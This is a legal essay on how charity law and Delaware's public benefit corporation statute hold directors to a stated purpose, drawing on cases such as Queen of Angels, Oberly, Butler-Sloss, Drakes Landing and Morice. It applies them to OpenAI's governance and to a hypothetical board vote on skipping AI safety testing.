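A charity's purpose can change lawfully, mainly through a doctrine called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". According to Chan Loui, a court may allow a new purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The state attorney general takes part in the case, and the assets must go to a purpose reasonably close to the original.

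Lawyers usually illustrate how high that bar is with the Buck Trust. Beryl Buck, a widow who died in 1975, left oil stock worth roughly $10 million for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. Shell later bought the oil company, and within a decade the fund held several hundred million dollars, all of it for one of the richest counties in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court for permission to spend some of it in neighbouring counties, where poverty was much worse. In 1986, after a trial lasting months, Judge Homer Thompson refused. Spending the money in Marin was neither impossible nor impracticable, and he held that cy pres does not apply merely because the money would do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up its role, and a new foundation took over the fund for Marin alone.

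If efficiency were a ground for cy pres, almost every charity's purpose would be open to revision, since someone can nearly always name a better use for the money. But the result was hard on poor people a few miles from the county line, and some scholars understandably want directors to have more discretion.

Incorporated charities may have more room to change their purposes than trusts like Beryl Buck's. A corporation's board or members can often amend its purposes by following the steps in its charter and state law. The law is less settled on whether assets already devoted to the old purpose stay tied to it. Chan Loui says they do unless a court agrees otherwise, and *Queen of Angels* supports that view for California. The Delaware Supreme Court was more permissive in *Oberly*, saying that someone who endows a charitable corporation makes an outright gift for its corporate purposes and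 chooses "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". The difference could matter to OpenAI, which is a Delaware corporation with assets in California and which rewrote its purpose in 2020.

### Choices that fall within the purpose

Mr Justice Michael Green's High Court judgment in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2022) shows how an English court behaves once it is satisfied about scope. The case concerned the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, charities of the Sainsbury supermarket family with about £42 million and £22 million respectively. Their trustees wanted to stop investing in companies whose business did not fit the Paris climate agreement. This would rule out more than half of all publicly traded companies and might lower the return, so the trustees asked the court whether they were allowed to do it.

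In the leading precedent, a 1992 case brought by the Bishop of Oxford against the Church of England's investment managers, the court held that trustees should normally start by seeking the best financial return. It also held that they "should not" invest in a business that conflicts with the charity's own objects, as when a cancer charity buys tobacco shares. The trustees in Green's case had read this as an absolute ban, so they had considered which companies conflicted with their purposes more carefully than what excluding them would cost. Green rejected that reading and held that trustees have a discretion and must weigh how likely and how serious the conflict is against the likely financial loss. If they do this properly and reach a reasonable policy, nobody can criticise them for it, even if a judge would have chosen differently.

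The Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, and the Attorney General argued that the trustees had not yet shown that they had done the weighing. Green thought the trustees would have been wise to write down their reasons, but he found the evidence sufficient and approved the policy. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, an academic note on the case, describes the decision as giving trustees more discretion than lawyers had thought they had.

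Green also noted that a charity has no beneficiaries who can consent to a conflict, apart from the Attorney General acting for the public. Fried had treated the absence of owners as a reason for courts to look harder, but Green treated the absence of anyone to consent as a further reason to leave the matter to the trustees. I don't think both judges can be fully right, but Fried was dealing with the closure of a hospital, which is hard to undo, and Green with an investment policy, which trustees can revise the next year.

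*Oberly* also covers directors who have a personal stake in a transaction. The F.M. Kirby Foundation had 80% of its assets in shares of Alleghany, a company that the family also controlled. A federal tax on foundations with large business holdings forced the foundation to reduce its stake. In 1985 it swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby was chairman of Alleghany and president of the foundation's board, and all four foundation directors owned a lot of Alleghany stock. The foundation's lawyer asked for a premium over the market price, Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount, and they settled on the market price.

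The Attorney General wanted the court to apply trust law, which all but forbids self-dealing. The Delaware Supreme Court applied corporate law instead, as Judge Gesell had done in the Sibley Memorial Hospital case. The court still held that the directors had a personal interest in the deal, because they owned stock in the company on the other side. They had to prove that the swap was entirely fair, and the court concluded that it was.

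The foundation's purposes played almost no part in this. Its certificate required it to operate for "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes", which covers most of what any charity does, and the judges easily found that exchanging one portfolio for another did not change those purposes. Fred Kirby had also been the foundation's only member for eleven years, although the certificate required three. He had then secretly appointed his wife and children as members and removed his siblings from the board. The court held that eleven years was clearly too long, but the breach was over and nobody had shown harm to the charity, whose assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his direction.

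### Is obedience a separate duty?

Scholars disagree, as Palmiter describes, about whether the law needs a duty of obedience in addition to the duties of care and loyalty. Rob Atkinson, writing in 2008, thought obedience was the more basic duty, on which the other two rest. Linda Sugin argued in 2007 that without it, nothing in the law of nonprofit governance would positively require directors to pursue charitable goals. Directors who are careful and honest in the business sense might serve the mission, but she was "not convinced that they always will". Peggy Sasso made a similar case in 2003, partly because she thought a named duty would remind boards of their purpose.

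Marion Fremont-Smith, in her 2004 treatise on nonprofit governance, objected that a duty of obedience is not an appropriate standard unless directors must also make sure that the charity meets the needs of its own time. The Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures, left the duty out on the assumption that the duties of care and loyalty already contained it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners, similarly made fidelity to a charity's purposes part of the duty of loyalty in its *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2021).

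In each hospital case, the charity's purpose would have bound the directors whether the duty to follow it was a separate "duty of obedience" or part of the duty of loyalty. The judges in *Queen of Angels* and *Oberly* never used the phrase "duty of obedience", and Palmiter found only five Delaware cases that did. The label would start to matter if a court took "part of loyalty" to mean that honest belief was enough, because a sincere board could then direct a charity to any purpose. Palmiter similarly worries that directors who hear only about care and loyalty will conclude that they need only be diligent and personally honest.

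Fremont-Smith objects that a rigid purpose can keep a charity doing something that nobody needs any more. Defenders of the duty of obedience answer that cy pres exists for those cases. The Buck Trust case suggests that cy pres answers only part of the objection, since it doesn't help a charity whose purpose is still workable but second-best.

### Limits on private benefit

Federal tax law limits charities in ways that hardly depend on how anyone interprets their purposes. To be exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity must operate for charitable ends, and none of its net earnings may go to insiders such as founders and directors, though it may pay them reasonable salaries.

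A related rule lets a charity benefit outsiders only incidentally. The American Campaign Academy trained people to work on political campaigns, and nearly all of its graduates went to work for Republicans. In 1989 the United States Tax Court upheld the denial of its tax exemption because the training benefited Republican candidates too much, even though no insider had taken any money.

Losing its tax exemption can ruin a charity and hurt the people it serves, so since 1996 Congress has also taxed the person who gains from an excessive payment. Suppose a charity pays its founder $1.5 million for work worth $500,000. The founder owes a tax of 25% of the $1 million excess, or $250,000, and must return the excess with interest. If he fails to return it in time, he owes a further tax of 200%, or $2 million. Directors who knowingly approved the payment can owe a smaller tax. The tax authorities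 will presume that a payment was reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on figures for comparable jobs, and recorded their reasons at the time.

These rules are fairly easy to apply, even to a charity as ambitious as OpenAI's nonprofit, because they mostly depend on what something was worth. But a board can pay everyone a fair wage and make reckless decisions about its mission without breaking them. Directors who let a charity operate for purposes that the tax code does not allow may also breach the duty of obedience, according to a casebook that Palmiter quotes. But the code's list of charitable purposes is very broad.

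### Applying the law to OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would lose control of the business. The nonprofit would receive a minority stake and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Chan Loui argued that the nonprofit would be abandoning its purpose.

Chan Loui expected OpenAI to answer that it was changing only its activities, and that the nonprofit would still benefit humanity, but with money instead of control. She thought this answer plausible for a charity with general purposes but weak for OpenAI, because she saw the nonprofit's main activity as overseeing the development of AGI. In her view, a foundation that gave away money while others built AGI would have a different purpose.

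The text does not settle this in her favour. The certificate in force gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The words she quotes do not mention control, and they include funding as one of the means. The certificate does refer to developing the technology "safely", but among the things the corporation "may also" support. Her argument from OpenAI's conduct is stronger. In *Queen of Angels* the judges read the articles in the light of what the corporation had done and told the public for decades. OpenAI had told investors that the nonprofit's purpose came before profit, and had advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". A judge who followed the California court would count such statements. But the Queen of Angels articles also named a hospital, and it is unclear how that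 court would have ruled if conduct had been the only evidence.

If the plan did change the purpose, OpenAI would have needed cy pres. Chan Loui thought the only possible ground was impracticability, since management said investors would not provide enough capital while the nonprofit kept control. She rejected that ground because the purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, which does not require OpenAI to build it first. Experts who fear the technology had argued that the nonprofit could pursue it more slowly.

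Fried would have been interested in OpenAI's financing. In April 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion on terms that could require it to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. A judge would have started with those terms to find out whether the money had driven the change of purpose or the new purpose had created a need for the money. OpenAI later gave up its original restructuring plan and left the nonprofit in control. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made a different argument from charity law, that his gifts had created a charitable trust.

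### The wider the purpose, the less lies outside it

The directors lost in *Queen of Angels*, *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat* and the Buck Trust, where the purpose named a hospital or a county. They won in *Oberly* and *Butler-Sloss*, where the purposes were much broader. In *Oberly*, the Kirby certificate covered nearly everything charitable. In *Butler-Sloss*, the two Sainsbury trust deeds provided for general charitable purposes, so the trustees had chosen environmental protection themselves and could presumably have chosen something else. Five cases do not prove a rule, and these differ in other ways, but a judge can stop directors from departing from a purpose only if that purpose excludes something.

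OpenAI's purpose is limited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a board that sold everything to build an opera house would clearly be acting outside it. Chan Loui's complaint about spending on health care and education relies on the same limit in a less obvious case. The purpose is very broad about what should happen with AGI, requiring only that it benefit everyone. Asking whether a decision falls within the purpose can therefore catch a board that leaves the field, but will rarely catch one that stays in it and behaves badly.

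The test is weaker still when directors can rewrite the charity's purpose. Katz (2005) observed that holding a charity to its mission "may seem vacuous" where it has no members, does not depend on gifts, and has a board with the same power as a company's board to set its goals. Katz cited one formulation of the law under which a charity that is not a trust may spend its unrestricted assets "for any pre- or post-amendment purpose". If that is right, the board of such a charity need only follow the amendment procedure to escape its purpose.

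### The release decision in a charity

Suppose a charity with OpenAI's purpose controls the company in the invented case, and its seven directors vote to release the product without the three months of safety tests.

In Version A no director owns shares. Releasing an AI product to the public is well within a purpose about AGI and its benefits, so the plaintiff, usually an attorney general, would gain nothing by arguing that the release fell outside that purpose. She might argue from *Oberly* that early release was a palpable and identifiable threat to the charity's goals. That argument could work if the company's experts had identified a particular serious danger, but probably not if they only wanted more time to look for one.

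She would do a little better by attacking how the directors reasoned. A judge who thought as Green did would want evidence that they had weighed the risk of skipping the tests against the benefit of early access. One sentence about humanity in the minutes is not evidence of that, and a judge like Fried would ask for the notes behind it. But she would lose if the directors had discussed the tests for an afternoon and kept a decent record.

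The result would be different if the charity's certificate required it to release AI systems only after independent safety testing. The directors would then lose, no matter what they had discussed or how sincerely they believed in early access.

In Version B four directors each gain $8 million through their shares in the company. Because they serve the charity's public, their position is close to that of the Kirbys, whose shares in another company gave them a reason to favour it over the foundation. The four would have to prove entire fairness unless they had left the decision to the three directors who owned no shares. *Oberly* allows this exception because the court treated approval by a neutral decision-maker as key to upholding such a transaction. The tax rules would probably add little, because the $8 million comes from a rise in the value of shares the directors already owned. The tax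 authorities would find it easier to ask how the directors had acquired them.

In Version C, three directors owe their positions to a chief executive who owns shares. The other four are a majority, so the court would defer under the usual count. Fried might have looked further. He faulted the hospital's board for relying on an investment bank with a stake in the sale and never discussing that conflict, even though no director received the bank's 1% fee. A chief executive who recommends immediate release and profits from it has the same kind of conflict.

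## The view that directors can be told to balance interests

Charity law holds directors to a purpose by giving them nothing else to serve. That suits donors better than investors, who usually want directors to care about their returns. In 2013 Delaware's legislature offered companies a compromise, the public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors have a duty to balance interests. Supporters think a statute can free directors from serving profit alone and still bind them. The form was unusual at first, but by 2026 nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had shares on public markets or planned to list soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

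### Why reformers wanted a statute

Strine (2014), then Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, argued in *Making It Easier for Directors To “Do The Right Thing”* that urging directors to be good was no use while only stockholders had power over them. Stockholders alone can vote, inspect the company's records or sue. In the lawyer Cydney Posner's account of the article, Strine thought that even independent directors tend to give way on matters of principle when large investors threaten to remove them. He thought that some states' "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider employees and neighbours, changed little because they require nothing of directors and usually give these groups no vote and no right to sue.

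The PBC statute required directors to balance interests, and stockholders could sue over it. The company had to name its public benefit in its charter and report on it to stockholders every two years. It needed two-thirds of the votes to give up the commitment. Strine called the result an "enforceable duty" to do the right thing.

He cared especially about what happens when someone buys the company. In an ordinary cash sale of control, directors cannot accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would treat workers or the environment better. The new owner will decide how to treat everyone else, so directors cannot protect those interests when they matter most.

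In *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (2014), Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues suspected that this was one reason founders had wanted the new form. Three of the four authors sat on the council of Delaware lawyers that drafts changes to the state's corporation law. They used the example of an invented company, Praise Video, a PBC that makes films and games reflecting Mennonite values. A publisher bids $50 a share and is likely to move into combat games. A group that includes one of Praise Video's own directors bids $41 and promises to run the business as before. Choosing the lower bid would cost the stockholders about $9 million.

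The authors expected the statute to let the directors consider more than the price. They also thought it "nearly impossible" for a court to second-guess a trade-off between money and a public benefit, because no judge can say whether Mennonite values are worth $9 million. But they thought a judge could examine what the mission got for the stockholders' $9 million without deciding what the mission was worth. The group bidding $41 had refused to keep the public benefit in the company's charter, and its promise depended on one man remaining chief executive.

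### Sections 362 and 365

Section 362(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is "intended to produce a public benefit" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must identify one or more specific public benefits. Under section 362(b), a public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on at least one category of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. This definition is wide enough to cover school lunches in one county and, probably, a benefit to all of humanity, even though the charter's benefits must be "specific".

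Section 365(a) requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation’s conduct", and the benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight these interests, so a board that nearly always puts money first and a board that seldom does could both say that they had balanced them. If a company's products reach a billion people, almost anyone could be materially affected.

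Section 365(b) then limits who can complain and about what. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person stands to gain from the public benefit or feels the effects of the company's conduct. A student whom MPower refused a loan could not claim that its directors had failed her under the balancing duty. The section also contains the safe harbor. When a decision involves the balance, a director "will be deemed to satisfy" her fiduciary duties to the stockholders and the corporation if the decision was:

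- informed;
- disinterested;
- "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, unless it would do so at an ordinary company. If there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the charter clause that frees directors from damages or the rules on when a company may pay its directors' legal costs, unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware's 2013 act required a company to write this protection into its charter, but since 2020 it has been the default. A court could still find that honest directors had failed to balance, and perhaps stop what they were doing, but the directors would be unlikely to have to pay personally.

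Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, explain that the 2020 amendments also removed the special vote a PBC needed to become an ordinary company. Strine had counted that vote among the things that made the commitment hard to abandon.

### The model act

Several other jurisdictions followed a model statute promoted by B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies socially responsible companies. Under that model, directors have to consider interests, not balance them as they must in Delaware. Under the D.C. Code's *Standard of conduct for directors*, the directors of a benefit corporation "shall consider the effects of any action upon" shareholders, customers, local communities, and the workers of the company and its suppliers, among others. A director can consider the effect on a supplier's workers and then do nothing about it.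 Balancing seems to require more, since it is hard to claim that a director balanced an interest that got no weight.

The model act is stricter than Delaware law about the benefit itself. Its companies must pursue a "general public benefit", which the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB298 SD1 PROPOSED*, a similar draft bill, defines as a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, "as measured by a third-party standard". A Delaware PBC can limit itself to one benefit, and using an outside standard is optional. Its directors choose the objectives and measures of success for the report they make every two years. A standard that the directors did not write would give a judge a better starting point.

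However, B Lab's model act also restricts lawsuits. Anyone who thinks a company has neglected its benefit can sue only through a special "benefit enforcement proceeding", and the company does not have to pay damages.

### MPower's rescue

For thirteen years lawyers had little more than the statute and academic articles to rely on. The first decision about PBC directors' duties was *Drakes Landing*, in which Cook ruled on MPower's emergency financing on 29 July 2026.

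MPower had lent more than $600 million to international students and appeared close to making a profit. But its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise new equity at more than $20 a share. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered help. Together they owned 25.5% of the common stock, and MPower owed them nearly $109 million. Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors.

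The funds first offered $15 million. On 30 January, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into stock at $2.04 a share, later $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share. After conversion the funds would own nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

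The board approved the terms the next day, with Tilden Park's two directors not voting, but kept the right to look for a better deal. It then set up a special committee of three directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and asked Gordian to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. Potential investors had from 6 March to 15 March to submit terms. The plaintiffs later complained that Gordian had not approached obvious candidates, such as the student lender Sallie Mae, and had turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million.

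MPower's lawyer recommended a stockholder vote, and its chief executive agreed. One of Tilden Park's directors objected. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a vote. Phillip Riese, a member of the committee, had said in January that stockholders should approve any dilutive transaction. On 28 March the committee approved the deal without a stockholder vote. The funds would lend about $28 million, and they gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers.

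Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued. They accused the committee of breaching its duties and the funds of helping it do so.

### Whether the directors had to get the best price

The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). Revlon's directors wanted one bidder to beat another, so they gave their favourite an option to buy two important divisions for at least $100 million less than they were worth. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the option down because it had ended the bidding. The court held that once the sale of a company becomes inevitable, directors must try to get the best price for the stockholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty.

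Cook had to decide whether *Revlon* is a standard of conduct or a standard of review. Cook found that some earlier Delaware decisions describe a duty to get the best price, while others deny that *Revlon* created any new duty and treat it as a reason for judges to review directors' decisions more closely.

He held that *Revlon*, as a standard of conduct, does not bind the directors of a PBC, because they cannot make the best price their only objective while balancing it against other interests. Strine had read the statute this way in 2014, and even the plaintiffs accepted that *Revlon* would need some modification.

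Enhanced scrutiny might survive as a standard of review. It exists because a sale of control tempts people, and a public benefit in the charter does not remove the temptation. Cook suggested the name "PBC" enhanced scrutiny for a test under which a court might consider whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether the test exists, but said the plaintiffs' claims would almost certainly have failed under it.

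Such a test would be difficult to apply. When a judge reviews the sale of an ordinary company, she asks only whether the directors acted reasonably to get the best price. A judge reviewing MPower's balance would need a view on how much dilution the stockholders should bear for the sake of future students. Alexander and colleagues had proposed a narrower test, which Cook quoted without adopting. Under this test, judges would ask whether the directors had acted reasonably to maximise the total value of the deal, and would leave them to divide that value between stockholders and the public. A judge could then object to an empty promise like the one in the Praise Video example. The test would be less useful against a board that had secured a real benefit for the public at an absurd cost, or a large profit at the public's expense.

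### Why the safe harbor ended the case

Cook dismissed the suit under section 365(b). He held that the plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee did not meet one of the safe harbor's conditions.

The plaintiffs had already conceded that the three committee members were disinterested. Cook noted that the statute does not define an "informed" decision. He left open whether a court should look for gross negligence, as under the business judgment rule, or for unreasonable efforts, as under enhanced scrutiny. The plaintiffs had conceded that they could not show gross negligence. Their complaint about Gordian's search might have suggested unreasonable efforts, but it concerned only the price. Cook reasoned that because PBC directors must balance three interests, a plaintiff has to allege that they failed to inform themselves about those interests.

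Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) takes this to mean that a plaintiff must prove the directors were ignorant of all three interests. If that is right, the result is strange, because directors who know everything about their borrowers and nothing about the price cannot balance the two. Ignorance of either ought to be enough. Requiring proof of ignorance of everything would make directors with a wide duty easier to defend than directors with a narrow one.

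The plaintiffs also argued that the committee had not balanced any interests, since nothing in the record showed that it had. Cook rejected this argument because they raised it only in a later brief, not in their complaint. They had not used their right as stockholders to inspect the company's records before suing. The committee therefore never had to explain whether or how it had considered the students.

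Cook read the remaining condition, about ordinary, sound judgment, as the old test for waste, which Delaware courts have long described in almost the same words. MPower had received money it badly needed, and the plaintiffs had not argued waste. The safe harbor therefore applied.

Section 365(b) also protected the funds, which had gained the most from the deal. A charter clause that frees directors from damages leaves the breach of duty in place, so a plaintiff may still sue an outsider who helped them commit it. Under section 365(b), the directors have satisfied their duties, so there is no breach that an outsider could have helped commit. Glover and Korn point out that a plaintiff might still bring a separate claim against a controlling stockholder for its own conduct. Cook did not consider whether the funds were controlling stockholders.

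### The limits of the ruling

The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence, and they sued without first looking at the company's records. The outcome can be different when plaintiffs contest the directors' motives. In October 2026 the same court blocked a plan to preserve the founders' voting control of Cloudflare, an internet company that is not a PBC. The judge found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove that a special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

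Cook dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so he described only what the plaintiffs had alleged. His remarks on several points, including bad faith, were not necessary to the result. A losing party in Delaware normally has thirty days to appeal. Sidley's commentary, published in September, mentions no appeal, and there seems to have been no later decision on the duties of PBC directors. The Delaware Supreme Court has not addressed the question.

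MPower's purpose was also narrow. Anyone can check how many international students it lends to and on what terms. But nobody in the case claimed that the deal had been bad for students. The plaintiffs complained about their own money, so Cook did not have to decide what happens when a stockholder claims the directors sacrificed the mission. That complaint would be more natural against an AI company whose stated benefit is the good of humanity.

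Corporate lawyers nevertheless drew practical lessons. Wachtell Lipton warned in a memo, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), that becoming a PBC is "not a free pass" and advised directors to make a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests. Glover and Korn gave similar advice but stressed that the quality of the deliberation would matter more than a mention of each interest in the minutes. Boards will presumably at least mention the interests, since that is easier than deliberating well, so future plaintiffs who claim that no balancing took place may find it harder to prove.

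### How much is left to enforce

According to the law professor David Yosifon (2026), the law gives the directors of an ordinary company no discretion over its goal and total discretion over how to pursue it. The balancing duty gives PBC directors much of the discretion over the goal as well. Critics can fairly ask what these directors have given up in return. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so the people the company is meant to benefit cannot. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, the court asks little more than whether the company received something for what it gave. If they failed to balance at all, the default rule in section 365(c) will usually protect them from damages.

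Alexander and colleagues gave an example of how little a duty to balance interests might achieve. A public benefit corporation (PBC) makes organic pet food and gives about a third of it to animal shelters. The founders sell the PBC at a 20% discount to a buyer who promises not to change its charter. Another company then takes over the buyer and cuts the donations of organic food to 5%. It makes up part of the difference with cheaper food, which the PBC must buy from its new owner at above the wholesale price. The charter still commits the PBC to helping shelters. Alexander and colleagues thought the founders would be "hard-pressed" to challenge the new balance, even if they had stock in the new owner. A court might also refuse to order a different balance, because it would have to supervise the PBC's donations for years.

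Strine's argument against constituency statutes can also be made against the PBC. He rejected those statutes because only stockholders had power over directors, and the same is true of a PBC. He recognised this difficulty, writing that the form would work only if socially responsible funds were willing to vote their "long-term consciences" instead of taking short-term gains, and if founders were sincere about their commitments. Its success therefore depends heavily on who owns the shares, which the statute does not control.

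Defenders can reply that the PBC form was meant mainly to protect good directors, not to restrain bad ones. Henry Ford lost the dividend case partly because he said openly that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry. Had his company been a PBC with that benefit in its charter, he could have said so in court and had a much better chance of keeping the money in the business. Likewise, a board that wants to delay a profitable product for the sake of safety can do so without pretending that the delay will eventually be profitable. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude from *Drakes Landing* that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Michael Dorff (2026) makes only a modest claim for the form in his title, *A Strong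 First Step*.

This reply is partly persuasive. Directors who want to pursue a mission are safer in a PBC than in an ordinary company. But the same protection covers directors who do not want to pursue it, because profit is one of the interests they are supposed to balance. A charity's directors who choose the lucrative option have to explain how it serves the charity's purpose, whereas a PBC's directors can say that they gave profit a lot of weight.

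### The release decision under a balancing duty

Suppose the company in the invented case is a PBC with OpenAI's purpose, and a stockholder sues over the vote to skip three months of safety tests.

In Version A no director owns shares, so the decision was disinterested. Whether the decision was informed depends, as under the business judgment rule, on whether the directors had seen and discussed the experts' request. The company is not being sold, so there is no obvious reason for a court to apply enhanced scrutiny.

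If the directors had not, and never asked about testing, the plaintiff might show gross negligence about safety. But they did know about the $8 billion. On a strict reading of Cook's reasoning, the plaintiff would have to show that they did not know about the money either. That requirement would defeat almost any complaint about safety, and a later judge might well refuse to read Cook that way.

A claim of waste would probably fail too. The company gave up nothing by releasing the product early, and it gained $8 billion in value. Any harm from the product would fall mostly on outsiders, and a test that compares what the company gave with what it received does not count that harm. The statute's wording could support a broader test. If the company's experts had warned that the system would help people build biological weapons, a judge might conclude that no person of ordinary, sound judgment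 would have approved the release, whatever the company gained. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* gave Cook no reason to consider that reading.

The email saying that the decision was about the $8 billion, and that the sentence on humanity was for the lawyers, would also hurt the directors less under this view than under the other two, because a PBC's directors are allowed to care about the $8 billion. The email might still help prove that they had ignored the public benefit altogether, and a court might then find that they had not balanced the interests. But without a conflict of interest, they would probably not have to pay damages.

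In Version B, four of the seven directors each gain $8 million because the company's shares have risen. Section 365(c) nearly settles the question in their favour, because the same shares would not create a conflict at an ordinary company. The four are therefore disinterested, and the safe harbor protects them as it protects the directors in Version A. If they had been running a charity, they would probably have had to prove that the decision was entirely fair.

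The rule has a practical basis, because founders and executives usually own shares, and if that counted as a conflict, many PBC boards could never use the safe harbor. But the shares still pull the four directors towards one of the three interests they are supposed to balance, and away from the people who would bear the risk. A company can write a stricter rule into its charter, and OpenAI has done something similar for safety decisions. Without such a rule, the plaintiff would have to find a conflict that would count at any company, such as a director's stake in a customer promised the new product first.

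## The view that a purpose this broad cannot be enforced

Balancing statutes let directors decide how to strike the balance, and charity law lets them make any choice within the stated purpose. Some lawyers go further and conclude that a purpose as broad as OpenAI's cannot be enforced. They argue that it permits almost any decision, so a court that claims to enforce it is only approving whatever the directors decided. They add that directors who answer to everyone in general are in practice not accountable to anyone. English judges developed the core of this argument two centuries ago in a dispute over a will.

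### A gift for benevolence and liberality

Ann Cracherode made her will in April 1801. After debts and legacies, she left the rest of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her relatives sued. The High Court of Chancery heard the case, *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, first under Sir William Grant in 1804 and then, on appeal, under Lord Eldon in 1805. Nobody accused the bishop of wrongdoing, and he told the court he claimed no personal benefit from the money.

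The relatives' lawyers attacked the words. Benevolence might mean charity, they argued, but liberality could mean almost anything. People had once thought it liberal to put on fights between gladiators, and a man might now show liberality by staging an exhibition of pictures. Grant and Eldon both held that the gift failed. Their argument has five steps:

1. A trustee holds property in his own name but must use it for other people, or for a purpose the giver chose.
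2. That obligation is real only if a court can enforce it, by correcting a trustee who misuses the property or by running the trust itself if he dies.
3. A court can do this only if it can tell a proper use from an improper one.
4. "Benevolence and liberality" excludes too little for that. Eldon observed that on such words a court could not have faulted the bishop for spending everything on liberal acts that no lawyer would call charity.
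5. A holder whom no court can correct is in the position of an owner. In Grant's words, quoted in ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a note for tax planners, "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership and not trust".

Cracherode had not meant to make the bishop the owner, and he did not claim to be, so the money went to her relatives.

When a trust's purpose is hopelessly vague, trust law undoes the gift rather than let the trustee carry on. Company law has no equivalent, since no Delaware judge will hand a corporation's assets back to its founders because its purpose is vague. Lawyers who apply *Morice* to directors therefore adopt its objection to vague purposes without its remedy. This leaves the directors in control of the assets, as the bishop would have been if the court had let him carry on.

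### One word too many

The rule can be harsh. Caleb Diplock left most of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects in England that his executors would choose. They distributed more than £250,000 among about 140 institutions, all of which could fairly claim to be both charitable and benevolent. Some of his relatives then challenged the will, and the House of Lords ruled for them by four votes to one in *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson* (1944).

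The majority held that "or" allowed the executors to spend everything on objects that were benevolent but not charitable, and that it made no difference that they had not done so. If Diplock had written "charitable and benevolent", the gift would have been valid. Lord Simonds explained that a court knows what is charitable, but "what is benevolent the court knows not".

Lord Wright dissented in the House of Lords. He thought Diplock had used two words for a single class of good causes, as people do. He also doubted that "charitable" was much clearer than "benevolent". An earlier judge had written that probably "not one man in a thousand" understood the legal meaning of "charitable". Among the old cases, Wright found a charitable grant of pasture for villagers who could afford three cows, a group he thought might be very small.

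### Why a gift to charity survives

Wright was correct that "charity" is not a precise word, but Grant had treated it as settled in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* that a gift for a charitable purpose, "however general", does not fail for uncertainty. If someone leaves their fortune to charity without specifying further, the courts will ensure that it is used for charity.

One reason is that the courts have their own definition of charity. A statute of 1601 listed charitable uses, including schools of learning and the repair of bridges, ports and churches, and judges extended the list by analogy. In 1891 Lord Macnaghten sorted these uses into relief of poverty, education, religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community. The last heading is narrower than benevolence. In the House of Lords' *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947), a case about a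 group opposed to experiments on animals, the judges stressed that not everything beneficial to the community is charitable in law. A judge considering a gift to charity can therefore consult several centuries of cases and does not have to rely on her own idea of goodness.

The other reason is that charities have an enforcer. Grant said that a trust needs somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance". The Attorney General fills that role for charities, an arrangement ITPA calls somewhat artificial. Trusts for broad purposes have tended to fail without both a definition and an enforcer. A settlement to maintain "good relations between nations" and protect independent newspapers failed because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were uncertain. A county council's trust for "any or all or some of the inhabitants" of West Yorkshire, who numbered about two and a half million,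 also failed.

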